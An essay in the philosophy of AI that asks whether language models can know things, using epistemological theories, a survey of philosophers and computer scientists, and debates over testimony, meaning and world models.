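# Whether artificial systems can be said to know things when their internal states are opaque

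## What it is to know something

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and when they may claim to have it. Most of its examples are human beings, but in recent years people have begun to say that language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also know things. It is not obvious what "know" means there. In an example from the philosopher L.A. Paul, someone asks a chatbot with no access to the web where the Koraku-en Garden is, and it answers "Okayama". The answer is correct. *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a text from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, places the garden at the rear of Okayama Castle.

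The user may now say that the chatbot knows where the garden is, which is a stronger claim than that its answer was true. A program that picks at random from a list of Japanese cities will also sometimes print "Okayama", and its answer will be just as true, but nobody would rely on it. The philosopher Edward Craig proposed that people use the category of knowledge to flag reliable informants, so that others can tell whom to trust (*The Analysis of Knowledge*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, "it knows" is partly a recommendation. Craig's proposal concerns the purpose of the word and leaves open what must be true of the chatbot for the recommendation to be correct.

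### Knowing that, knowing how, and truth

A knowledge attribution is a claim of the form "S knows that p", where S is the supposed knower and p is a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "The chatbot knows where Koraku-en is" can be restated in this form as "The chatbot knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama".

Other uses of "know" are harder to restate. Susan may know Alyssa, meaning that she is acquainted with her, and she may know how to ride a bicycle. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), citing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, notes that knowing how has to do with performance, and philosophers still argue about its relation to knowing that. The difference matters for chatbots because everyday remarks about them shift between the two. Someone who says that a chatbot knows how to write a polite letter credits it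 with an ability, and a run of polite letters is good evidence of that ability. But a correct answer that Koraku-en is in Okayama may leave open whether the chatbot knows that fact.

Knowing is also factive, which means that nobody can know that p unless p is true. Hillary Clinton did not win the 2016 US presidential election, so nobody knows that she won it, however sure many people were beforehand. People sometimes say "I knew she was going to win" about a candidate who lost, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such remarks that the verb "know" is not factive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists treat these remarks as exaggeration. People can believe falsehoods, so if the chatbot had answered "Kyoto", one could argue that it believed the garden is in Kyoto, but not that it knew this. A claim can be true before anyone checks it, as when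 a coin has landed heads but nobody has looked.

### Justified true belief and Gettier's objection

Since a lucky guess can be true, knowledge must take more than truth. The best-known attempt to state the rest is the justified-true-belief analysis, on which S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this analysis was first spelled out by its twentieth-century critics, and the common belief that philosophers had accepted it for most of their history is a convenient fiction.

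Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires it. Colin Radford imagined Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, but correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he must once have learned it, but does not believe it. Opponents reply either that Albert has a tacit belief or that he does not know. A chatbot that gives right answers with no sign of conviction is in some ways a purer case than Albert's, because nobody can assume that it has any beliefs.

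The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and is right, he still did not know that it would. Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. Internalists hold that it depends on states internal to the believer, and many also require that the believer have access to those states. Externalists allow other facts to count, such as how reliable the believer's methods are. Both camps can accept a distinction between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of them. Suppose Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe that the place is dangerous when a black cat crosses the street. She does not know that it is dangerous, because her belief does not rest on her evidence. The same distinction applies to the Koraku-en case.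 The chatbot's training text may contain many sound descriptions of the garden, but those descriptions may not be why it produced "Okayama".

In everyday speech, we sometimes count less than this as knowledge. If a teacher wonders how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it seems enough to count those who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. John Hawthorne and others have taken such cases to show that "knows" has a weak sense that requires only true belief. Much casual talk about what chatbots know would fit this sense, if chatbots have beliefs. But most philosophers who accept the weak sense also accept a stronger one, and theories of knowledge are about the stronger one.

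In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that a person can have a justified true belief and still lack knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if someone is justified in believing one proposition, deduces a second from it and accepts the second for that reason, they are justified in believing the second too.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His belief is therefore true, and it is justified because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence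 for. Yet he does not know it, because he inferred it from a count of Jones's coins, and it is his own coins that make it true.

Cases of this kind are older than Gettier's paper. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and finds real water there under a rock.

An obvious repair is to add that S must not have inferred p from anything false. This handles Smith's case, but not that of James, who looks at a field, sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog, and believes that there is a dog in the field. His belief is true because a real dog is hidden a few feet away, and he made no inference. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the same problem arises for any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth. A justified belief can meet the condition and still be false, and the case can then be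 altered so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary, who has good eyesight, mistakes her husband's brother for her husband and concludes that her husband is in the living room. By chance he is there too, out of her sight. After several decades of proposals, epistemologists still have no widely accepted analysis of knowledge.

### The main successors

On the simplest version of reliabilism, S knows that p if p is true, S believes it, and the belief came from a cognitive process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. Alvin Goldman gave the view its standard defence. Fred Dretske was drawn to an account of this kind partly because he wanted to allow that a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without the intellectual operations that traditional analyses describe. An account that allows for animal knowledge is a natural place to start for anyone who hopes to show that chatbots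 can know things.

Tracking theories, of which Robert Nozick's is the best known, require that if p were false, S would not believe it. In the Koraku-en example, the chatbot meets this condition only if it would have answered differently had the garden been in another city. Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's condition because it has awkward results in sceptical scenarios, though many keep a related requirement that the belief could not easily have been false.

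Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge requires the believer to deserve credit for the truth of the belief. Ernest Sosa compares believing with archery. One gust of wind may blow a skilful shot off course and another blow it back, so that the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. For Sosa, a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's skill. A system that learned from other people's writing may not meet this condition, since the skill may belong to the writers.

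In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson gave up trying to analyze knowledge into other components, though he accepts that knowing has necessary conditions, including truth. He holds that knowledge is the most general factive mental state, and that philosophers should use it to explain notions such as evidence, rather than the reverse. Someone who follows Williamson must therefore ask from the start whether the chatbot has mental states, and whether any of them is knowledge.

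### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers set the weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample questions and answers, and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. The weights don't change after training. When a user asks about Koraku-en, the model turns each token of the question into a list of numbers and recalculates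 these lists layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens according to their relevance. The numbers it computes in these layers for a particular input are its activations. The model uses the final activations to compute probabilities for the next token, adds a token to the text, and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Developers can print out every weight and activation, but the system is opaque even to them in the sense that they often cannot tell which of these numbers relate to Koraku-en, or how "Okayama" became the likely answer.

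Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from such a description that the model only predicts tokens and so cannot know anything. This inference ignores the later stages of training and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. They are equally wary of inferring real competence from a correct answer. A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or because some superficial pattern in the wording happens to correlate with the right answers.

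### Whether it knows, and whether anyone may say so

Gettier's story works because the reader learns that Smith himself will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and Smith knows neither. Somebody who only heard Smith say that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket, and later found this to be true, would probably have concluded that Smith knew it. People who use a chatbot are in much the same position as that listener when they get a true answer without learning how the chatbot reached it.

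Whether the system knows that p is therefore a separate question from whether anyone is entitled to say that it does. The system knows that p if p is true and the system meets the other conditions for knowledge, even if nobody has discovered that it meets them. Whether someone is entitled to say so depends on their evidence. Smith's listener might be entitled to say that Smith knows and still be wrong. A pupil who has learned the date of a queen's death but freezes in the examination may well know it, even though the examiner has no grounds for saying so.

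Opacity affects the evidence available to someone who says that a system knows something. An argument that opacity also settles whether the system knows it needs a further premise, such as that a knower must have access to the grounds of its own beliefs. Philosophers dispute that premise for humans too.

### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues published a survey of 105 people in 2024. About half described themselves as philosophers and 36% as computer scientists. The questions included "Do large language models have knowledge (empirically, in practice, now)?" and "Can large language models have knowledge (in theory)?"

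| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have it in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Many respondents said instead that the question was too unclear, that there is no fact of the matter, or that they were undecided. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, so the philosophers' reluctance did not come from a general refusal to attribute knowledge to non-humans. However, the wording of that question meant that some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

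These figures come from a small sample that does not represent either profession, because the researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts at other universities. The computer scientists favoured the view that systems already know things by a margin of about one person. Neither question named a model or distinguished knowing that from knowing how. The respondents were judging the systems of 2024 or earlier, and no later survey seems to have put the same questions to both groups.

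The survey also asked people to rate five definitions of knowledge. Among the computer scientists, 52% accepted true belief alone as knowledge, while 49% of the philosophers rejected it. A definition based on intellectual virtue did well with both groups, at 57% and 62%. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about language models because they hold slightly different definitions. That may be right, but it cannot be established from group totals, which do not show whether the people who accepted the looser definition also answered yes. Some 84% of the philosophers rejected the definition that the paper derives from Williamson, but they were not necessarily rejecting his view, because the paper's version, the presence of p in a "knowledge bank", leaves out the factive mental state that is central to it.

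A small test in the same paper shows how much the verdict can depend on the definition. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The researchers concluded that the model did not know that platypuses are mammals on a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires all of a subject's beliefs to be consistent with the proposition in question. They concluded that it did know on a justification-based definition, because it gave correct reasons when asked to explain, and also on a looser, predictive definition that tolerates an occasional error. They tried only a few questions, and the strict verdict looks too harsh. Many people would say that mammals do not lay eggs, meaning that mammals in general do not, and would still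 know that the platypus is a mammal.

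## Carrying information and knowing it

"Knowledge" can mean a state, a record, or a message. A guide at Koraku-en knows that the garden is in Okayama, which is a state of the guide. The ministry's text about the garden is a record, which stores the same information whether or not anyone is reading it. When a visitor asks the way and the guide answers, the answer is a message, which carries the information from one party to another on a particular occasion. In ordinary English, we speak of the guide's knowledge of the area, the knowledge in an encyclopedia, and experts sharing their knowledge with the public.

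Knowledge attributions concern the state of knowing. Unlike a record or a statement, that state is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. If the garden were in Kyoto, the ministry's text could still place it in Okayama and the guide could still tell visitors it was there, but nobody could know that it was. A record can also outlast everyone who knew what it contained.

An encyclopedia contains information without believing or knowing it. If a printer's error changes "Okayama" to "Okazaki", readers may come to believe something false, but the encyclopedia has no belief that could change. If one entry places a garden in Okayama and another places it in Kyoto, the contradiction will remain until a person notices it. Nobody would call the encyclopedia confused or irrational, because it doesn't believe either entry.

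Many people think that a language model is in the same position. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. An encyclopedia, even one with a good search function, contains the information that p and supplies it to users, but does not know that p.
2. So containing the information that p and supplying it to users is not enough for knowing that p.
3. A language model contains information from texts that people wrote and supplies it to users, and it does nothing further that would amount to knowing.
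4. So a language model does not know that p.

The first premise is hard to deny and the second follows from it, so the argument depends on the third. Even the claim that a model "contains" information is disputable. A database can store a proposition as a separate entry, but training creates no such entries in a model's weights. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, concludes that a chatbot does not "keep track" of information about the world at all. If Hill is right, comparing a model to an encyclopedia overstates what the model contains.

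The claim that a model does nothing further is harder to assess. Unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can combine the location of the garden with other facts to plan a day trip, and it can write sentences that are not in its training text. But a pocket calculator also gives results that nobody put into it, and few people say that it knows arithmetic. Anyone who rejects the third premise therefore has to say which further abilities a store of information would need in order to know things.

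### Popper's knowledge without a knower

The argument above assumes that knowing is a state of a subject. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, accepted that such states exist but denied that a theory of scientific knowledge should study them. He distinguished a first world of physical objects, a second world of mental states and dispositions to act, and a third world of the contents of thought, which includes theories, problems, arguments, and the contents of journals, books and libraries. He placed scientific knowledge in the third world. In his view, Locke, Hume, Russell and others overlooked scientific knowledge by studying beliefs, since scientists often propose conjectures without claiming to know them or even believing them.

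Popper used two thought experiments to argue that the third world is independent. In one, all machines and tools are destroyed, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from them. After much suffering, civilization may recover. In the other, the libraries are destroyed too, and civilization does not re-emerge for many millennia.

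Popper also described a set of books of logarithms that a computer has calculated and printed. He held that each figure in them is an item of objective knowledge, even if nobody ever reads it. On his account, something is a book because somebody could in principle decipher it.

This description fits a language model quite well. If a computer's unread tables contain objective knowledge, then so does a chatbot's answer about Koraku-en, and perhaps the weights that produced it. Nobody can yet read the weights, but that would not rule this out, because Popper asked only that deciphering be possible in principle.

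However, Popper's objective knowledge does not have to be true. He said that almost every book contains it, "true or false", and he included refuted theories and open problems in the third world. In this sense, a chatbot that answered "Kyoto" would have produced objective knowledge too. Popper also distinguished this sense of the word from the one in which a person says "I know". His view therefore allows us to say that a chatbot contains knowledge, but does not support the claim that it knows where the garden is.

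The view is disputed even as an account of records. Popper considered the objection that a book without readers is only paper with black spots, and replied that a wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left. His thought experiments are less persuasive. The survivors in the first recover because they can read, so the contrast with the second shows that records matter greatly to people who can learn from them. Someone who values books only because they produce knowledge in readers can accept this.

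Susan Haack (2019) raises a more serious difficulty in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, which she wrote in 1980. She separates knowledge in the "state sense" from knowledge in the "content sense", meaning what is known. Popper wanted to explain how scientists make mistakes and build on their predecessors' work. Haack argues that he could not do this by describing theories and problems alone, because people make the mistakes and do the learning. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) makes a related criticism, that Popper never reconciled the autonomy of knowledge with the creative role he gave to the critical thinker. These objections seem right, since a conflict between two published theories can go unnoticed for a century if nobody compares them.

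The philosopher Anthony O'Hear went further and called Popper's third world an untenable "reification" of language and criticism. He argued that it encourages people to think that inhuman laws govern human knowledge. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this an odd charge to bring against Popper, who stressed human creativity and the constant interaction of his three worlds. O'Hear's charge concerns whether the third world exists as a separate realm, and someone who doubts that it does can still distinguish what a book contains from what its readers know.

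### Whether a source must know what it passes on

Philosophers use "testimony" for any act of telling, spoken or written. People know their own birthdays, for example, because their parents told them. On a traditional view, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer, so a hearer can come to know that p from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows that p. This view would provide a short argument for machine knowledge. If users come to know by a chatbot's testimony that Koraku-en is in Okayama, the chatbot must have known it.

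Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, rejects the traditional view. In *Learning from Words* (2008) she describes Stella, a schoolteacher and devout Christian who believes on faith that creationism is true and evolutionary theory is false. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her beliefs. Because she thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence supports, she prepares a biology lesson from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, without mentioning her own opinion. The pupils believe her.

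Lackey concludes that the pupils know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although Stella does not. If knowledge requires belief, Stella cannot know it, because she does not believe it. According to Lackey, the pupils' knowledge depends on the reliability of Stella's statement, which can be reliable even though her belief on the subject is not.

The pupils were not merely lucky that a creationist didn't teach them creationism, if we suppose that Stella's sense of duty is so firm that she would never have done so. A more plausible reply is that their knowledge came from the biologists behind Stella's books, and she only relayed it. On this weaker version of the traditional view, somebody in the chain must know that p, but the last speaker need not. A chatbot's answer of "Okayama" might then give a user knowledge if the chatbot produced it because people who knew where the garden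 is had written about it.

Popper's logarithm tables count against even the weaker version, at least as a rule for every source of knowledge. The first person to look up a figure in them can come to know a logarithm that nobody knew before, because someone has good reason to think the program that produced the tables calculates logarithms correctly. Nobody has an equally good reason to trust everything a language model writes, since the procedure that produces its true statements also produces false ones in equally fluent prose.

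Stella also differs from a chatbot in that she understands what she is saying and chose it because the evidence supports it. Her case shows that a speaker can pass on knowledge of p without having it, but not that the source can lack a mind. A thermometer is an example of a source without a mind. Someone who reads the temperature from a good thermometer comes to know it, and no one supposes that the thermometer knew it first. In the same way, biologists learn from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

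A user can therefore learn from a chatbot that Koraku-en is in Okayama even if the chatbot does not know it. Likewise, the fact that people have learned a lot from a chatbot does not show that it knows a lot.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

It is still unclear whether a user who learns from a chatbot is more like Stella's pupils or more like someone reading a thermometer. The answer affects what the user needs in order to be justified. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, gives the example of a new neighbour who says that the main road is closed. The hearer has no evidence either way about the neighbour's reliability. Reductionists about testimony hold that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the neighbour reliable before being justified in believing this. Anti-reductionists hold that the hearer may believe what people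 say unless there is some reason for doubt. People don't trust unfamiliar instruments by default in this way, so if chatbot output is not testimony, even an anti-reductionist should want evidence that the chatbot gets such questions right.

People who deny that a chatbot's output is testimony usually argue that testimony consists of assertions. Someone who asserts that a road is closed vouches for it, and others can hold them responsible if it is open. Ori Freiman, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2024 that standard theories exclude chatbots because these theories assume that a testifier must have intentions, answer to norms and be a proper object of trust. He considers these assumptions human-centred and proposes a wider concept, "AI-testimony". Those who keep the narrower concept can agree with Freiman about how people use chatbots, so the dispute is partly about which word to use.

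The testimony might instead come from someone other than the chatbot. In Communications of the ACM, Hill asks whether the testifier might be the whole group of people whose writing went into the training data. An answer would then also convey what many people say about a topic, which is useful if those people are diverse and make sense. The suggestion works fairly well for Koraku-en, since many people have presumably written that it is in Okayama. It works less well when a chatbot combines several texts into a claim that none of the writers made, because it is hard to see how they could have vouched for it. Hill also notes that hand-coding or restricted input might weaken the link between the answer and what people generally say.

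DuVall's thesis sets out eleven criteria for a credible expert and concludes that a language model can be one under the right conditions. It also concludes that a model cannot be a credible testifier of the ordinary kind under reductionism, anti-reductionism or a combination of the two, and that a belief based merely on a model's word is not justified. It seems strange that something could be a credible expert without being a credible testifier, and DuVall acknowledges the tension.

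Some of the difficulty comes from criteria that were designed for people. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, holds that a hearer should look for the best explanation of why a speaker said something, and should trust the speaker if the explanation is that they are sincere and competent. A user can check a chatbot's competence in geography by comparing its past answers with an atlas. But sincerity is saying what one believes, so to establish that a chatbot is sincere, the user must first settle whether it has beliefs. A reductionist could drop the sincerity requirement for machines and rely on their record of correct answers. A user who has confirmed many of a chatbot's answers about Japanese geography would then have a reason to believe the next one, but a first-time user would not.

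### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has developed the comparison with books into a general account of language models as a "cultural technology" that, like writing, printing or libraries, lets people draw on what others have found out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this view "bibliotechnism". According to bibliotechnism, language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, whereas a librarian has all three and can know things that a library only stores.

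Unlike libraries, language models write new sentences. If a model's words have meaning only because people wrote meaningful words first, it is unclear how a sentence nobody has written before could mean anything. Lederman and Mahowald answer by distinguishing basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in the basic way, which by definition requires a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions. A photocopy of the page also refers to him, but derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to the biographer. It would still refer to him if the page had blown into a faulty machine and nobody had meant to copy it.

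Lederman and Mahowald extend this to new sentences by imagining a simple program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another name from its data. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and probably new, but it is meaningful because its words come from human text and the program reliably preserves the structure of the original human sentence. A program that picks words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but they judge that this string would not be a meaningful sentence, because nothing in the process connects the words.

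Grammar alone does not make a sentence meaningful, since a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a language model's sentences are meaningful because the model learned from intelligible text. A model that had learned from gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. If this is right, a chatbot can write a new and meaningful sentence about Koraku-en without having a mind. The account does not explain why the chatbot's answers should be true, since false sentences are just as intelligible as true ones.

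### The problem of novel reference

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state facts under that name so that the user could guess who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody had called him that before, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from earlier uses in the training data.

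Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then talks about them by name. The named parts would not have existed before the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this systematically, but they predict that models can do it and ask what would follow.

A defender of the library view has to find some human being from whom the new name could get its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider these candidates:

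- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** They may have tied its words to the world. But models without such training also seem to produce meaningful text, and Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could manage the naming task too.
- **The developers.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. However, two teams might build the same model, one for conversation and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
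- **The user who wrote the prompt.** The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a random process with no intentions behind it, and Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that words can get their meaning from how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply, but object that a reader can also understand letters that the wind has formed in sand, which mean nothing.

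The last objection may have an answer. The words around "Marion Starlight" are causally connected with human writing, unlike sand. On the library view, the description of a revolutionary who was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction already has derivative meaning, and the new name could stand for whoever fits that description. Lederman and Mahowald would probably reply that each such addition makes the library view more complicated and less useful for prediction. A defender could also deny that the invented name refers to anyone, but would then have to say that apparently meaningful text is meaningless.

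Lederman and Mahowald think a simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Attributing this intention to the model would also help predict how it answers further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains and predicts its behaviour well, so the success of this explanation would be direct evidence that the model has them. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim to have proved interpretationism, but they conclude that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

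The example gives only modest support to this conclusion. It is a single conversation, and nobody searched the training data for the name. One clue, that Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, fits the Abbé Sieyès, who wrote *What Is the Third Estate?*, better than it fits Robespierre. Murray Shanahan and colleagues observed in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions may not have chosen an object when the game begins, and may name a different one if the user regenerates the final answer. The same could be true here. If the model identified Marion Starlight as Robespierre every time the conversation was rerun from the middle, it would be more reasonable to say that it had meant him all along.

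## What kind of thing can be a knower

If GPT-4 meant Robespierre by "Marion Starlight", it did something that no photocopier or library can do. Some philosophers would deny that he was what it meant, whatever further conversations showed, because they think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to mean, believe or know anything. For the same reason, they would deny that a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is, however many questions about Japan it gets right. Two groups of researchers argued about this in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024.

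### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul proposed that language models have a kind of knowledge, though perhaps not the kind that people ordinarily have.

Yildirim and Paul call the kind of knowledge that language models have "instrumental knowledge". A system has it because of its abilities, above all its ability to carry out the many tasks people give it. They suggest that next-word prediction produces this ability because ordinary text is full of tasks. The abbreviation "TL;DR" usually comes before a summary, and a French sentence next to an English one is often its translation. A model that infers which task a passage involves will predict the next word better than one that only follows the rules of grammar.

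People ordinarily have what Yildirim and Paul call "worldly knowledge", which depends on a world model, a representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, including what causes what. Someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can imagine both, using a rough model of how objects move. A guide at Koraku-en has a mental map on which the garden lies behind the castle, and can use it to tell a visitor which way to walk. A chatbot might print "Okayama" only because that word often occurs near "Koraku-en", without having any such map.

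Yildirim and Paul say that philosophers' analyses of knowledge are about worldly knowledge. We can therefore grant that a chatbot has instrumental knowledge without accepting that it knows anything in the philosophers' sense.

Yildirim and Paul tried the balancing question on GPT-4, asking it ten times in each of two wordings. The model answered correctly every time when the question was about a ball and a box, but wrongly eight times when it was about a sphere and a cube. They suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases were, based on how often such words occur together, and that this works less well for rarer phrases.

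The result is also a problem for their own definition. By that definition, GPT-4 knew instrumentally that a ball on a box is easier to balance, because it could produce this proposition in answer to a question and had many other abilities. Yet it usually denied nearly the same proposition when it was worded differently. A teacher would suspect that a pupil who did this had only learned a sentence. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the example is now better evidence about the definition than about what chatbots can do.

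Yildirim and Paul also suggest that a system that learns only from text could acquire a world model through compression. A model has too few weights to store its training text word for word, so training must find shorter ways to capture the regularities in it. People wrote much of that text to describe objects, places and events, and a compact model of those things would be a good way to predict what they wrote. But the same data can be compressed in many ways, and Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models compress their data in this way. They expect any world models to be partial, because a detailed one takes a lot of computation and a rough one is enough for many tasks. Predicting whether a liquid will flow left or right, for example, takes much less detail than predicting its exact path.

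### The reply that models are tools

In a short letter, *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson rejected the idea that large language models know things. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. It would be just as wrong to call a map ignorant. People make and use such things to find their way or to calculate, and it is the people who have the knowledge.

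Goddu and colleagues think a language model is another tool of this sort. It performs its users' tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by its users' standards. They call ChatGPT a pretend subject, built by real subjects to resemble them.

Goddu and colleagues separately argue that people get the idea of making something happen from their own and others' goal-directed actions, and that no amount of prediction can provide it. For example, someone who sees lights on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, and then green, yellow, red again can predict that green will come next without understanding that a traffic light outside is producing the sequence, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists already use for what animals learn about the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that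 pressing a lever brings food.

The traffic-light example gives only weak support to the claim that knowledge requires a grasp of causes. The person watching the wall does not know what causes the lights, but after enough repetitions may well know that green comes next. If so, prediction can sometimes yield knowledge without any grasp of causes. Knowing which city a garden is in does not seem to require much understanding of causes either. The traffic-light example counts more strongly against the idea that a chatbot understands why things happen.

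Being a tool also does not rule out knowing things. People breed and train guide dogs for a human purpose, and a guide dog can still know the way home. In their book *Going Whole Hog*, which defends the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe a "just an X" fallacy, which resembles Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. For example, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he is not just a basketball player.

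Goddu and colleagues could answer that they have given a reason for the "just". A guide dog has purposes apart from its owner's and would have them without training, whereas they think a language model has no purposes of its own. Their argument then depends on whether language models do lack such purposes, and on whether a knower needs them.

Yildirim and Paul published a response in the same journal later that year. Their original article had already suggested that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge, so Goddu and colleagues cannot refute the proposal just by showing that models lack the familiar kind. However, someone who asks whether a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is presumably means the familiar kind.

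### World models and functional competence

On Yildirim and Paul's account, a chatbot that lacks world models cannot have worldly knowledge. Experiments can partly settle whether it lacks them, and researchers have found signs of a simple world model in at least one small network, which learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. But in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Nicholas Shea reports the philosopher Sarah Fisher's point that language models do not seem to have a cognitive map of space, or many of the special systems people use to simulate situations.

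Even if Fisher is right, ordinary knowledge probably doesn't always need much of a world model. Many people know that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso but could not find either on a map, and they may know nothing else about the city. Yildirim and Paul could say that these people still have a sparse world model, in which capitals are cities and cities are places where people live. But if such a sparse model is enough, a chatbot that answers questions about capitals and cities might have one too.

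The other supposed gap is in linguistic competence. Kyle Mahowald, who also co-wrote the paper on libraries and librarians, argued earlier, in 2023, with other colleagues that language models acquire formal competence but not functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, while functional competence includes knowledge of the things and situations that people talk about.

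Yildirim and Paul doubt this because GPT-4 gave good answers to questions that seem to require knowledge of the world, including some of Mahowald and his colleagues' own examples. A sceptic might credit these answers to the later stages of training. Yildirim and Paul respond that such training changes only some of the model's output stages and leaves most of its weights alone. This response is weak because it is true of only some training methods, and developers can adjust all the weights during these later stages.

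Their better argument is that a model without this later training can sometimes learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. It must therefore already have had much of what the task requires.

GPT-4's mistakes about the sphere and the cube do not show that it lacked functional competence. Cappelen and Dever point out that children often give irrelevant answers or make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. The mistakes are still some evidence that GPT-4 did not know that particular fact. But if chatbots know nothing, it is probably not because they contain too little information about the world.

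### Worms and thermostats

Paul's more recent account of instrumental knowledge gives action a larger role. On this account, knowing something means possessing information and using it to guide action. She understands belief and justification in similarly practical terms. She applies the account to cases ranging from worms to machines, but excludes thermostats.

If knowing means possessing information and using it to guide action, it is not obvious how the definition excludes simple devices such as thermostats. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which sounds like a case of knowing under this definition. Some worms seem to do little more. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, tends to crawl towards the temperature at which it has recently fed.

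But the worm's response depends on what has happened to it. If it has gone hungry at a particular temperature, it tends to avoid that temperature afterwards. An ordinary thermostat has one response, which its makers fixed. Yildirim and Paul's earlier definition would also exclude the thermostat, because they require abilities across a wide range of tasks. A chatbot does well on this test, since it can use the location of Koraku-en to answer a question, plan a trip or correct a user's mistake.

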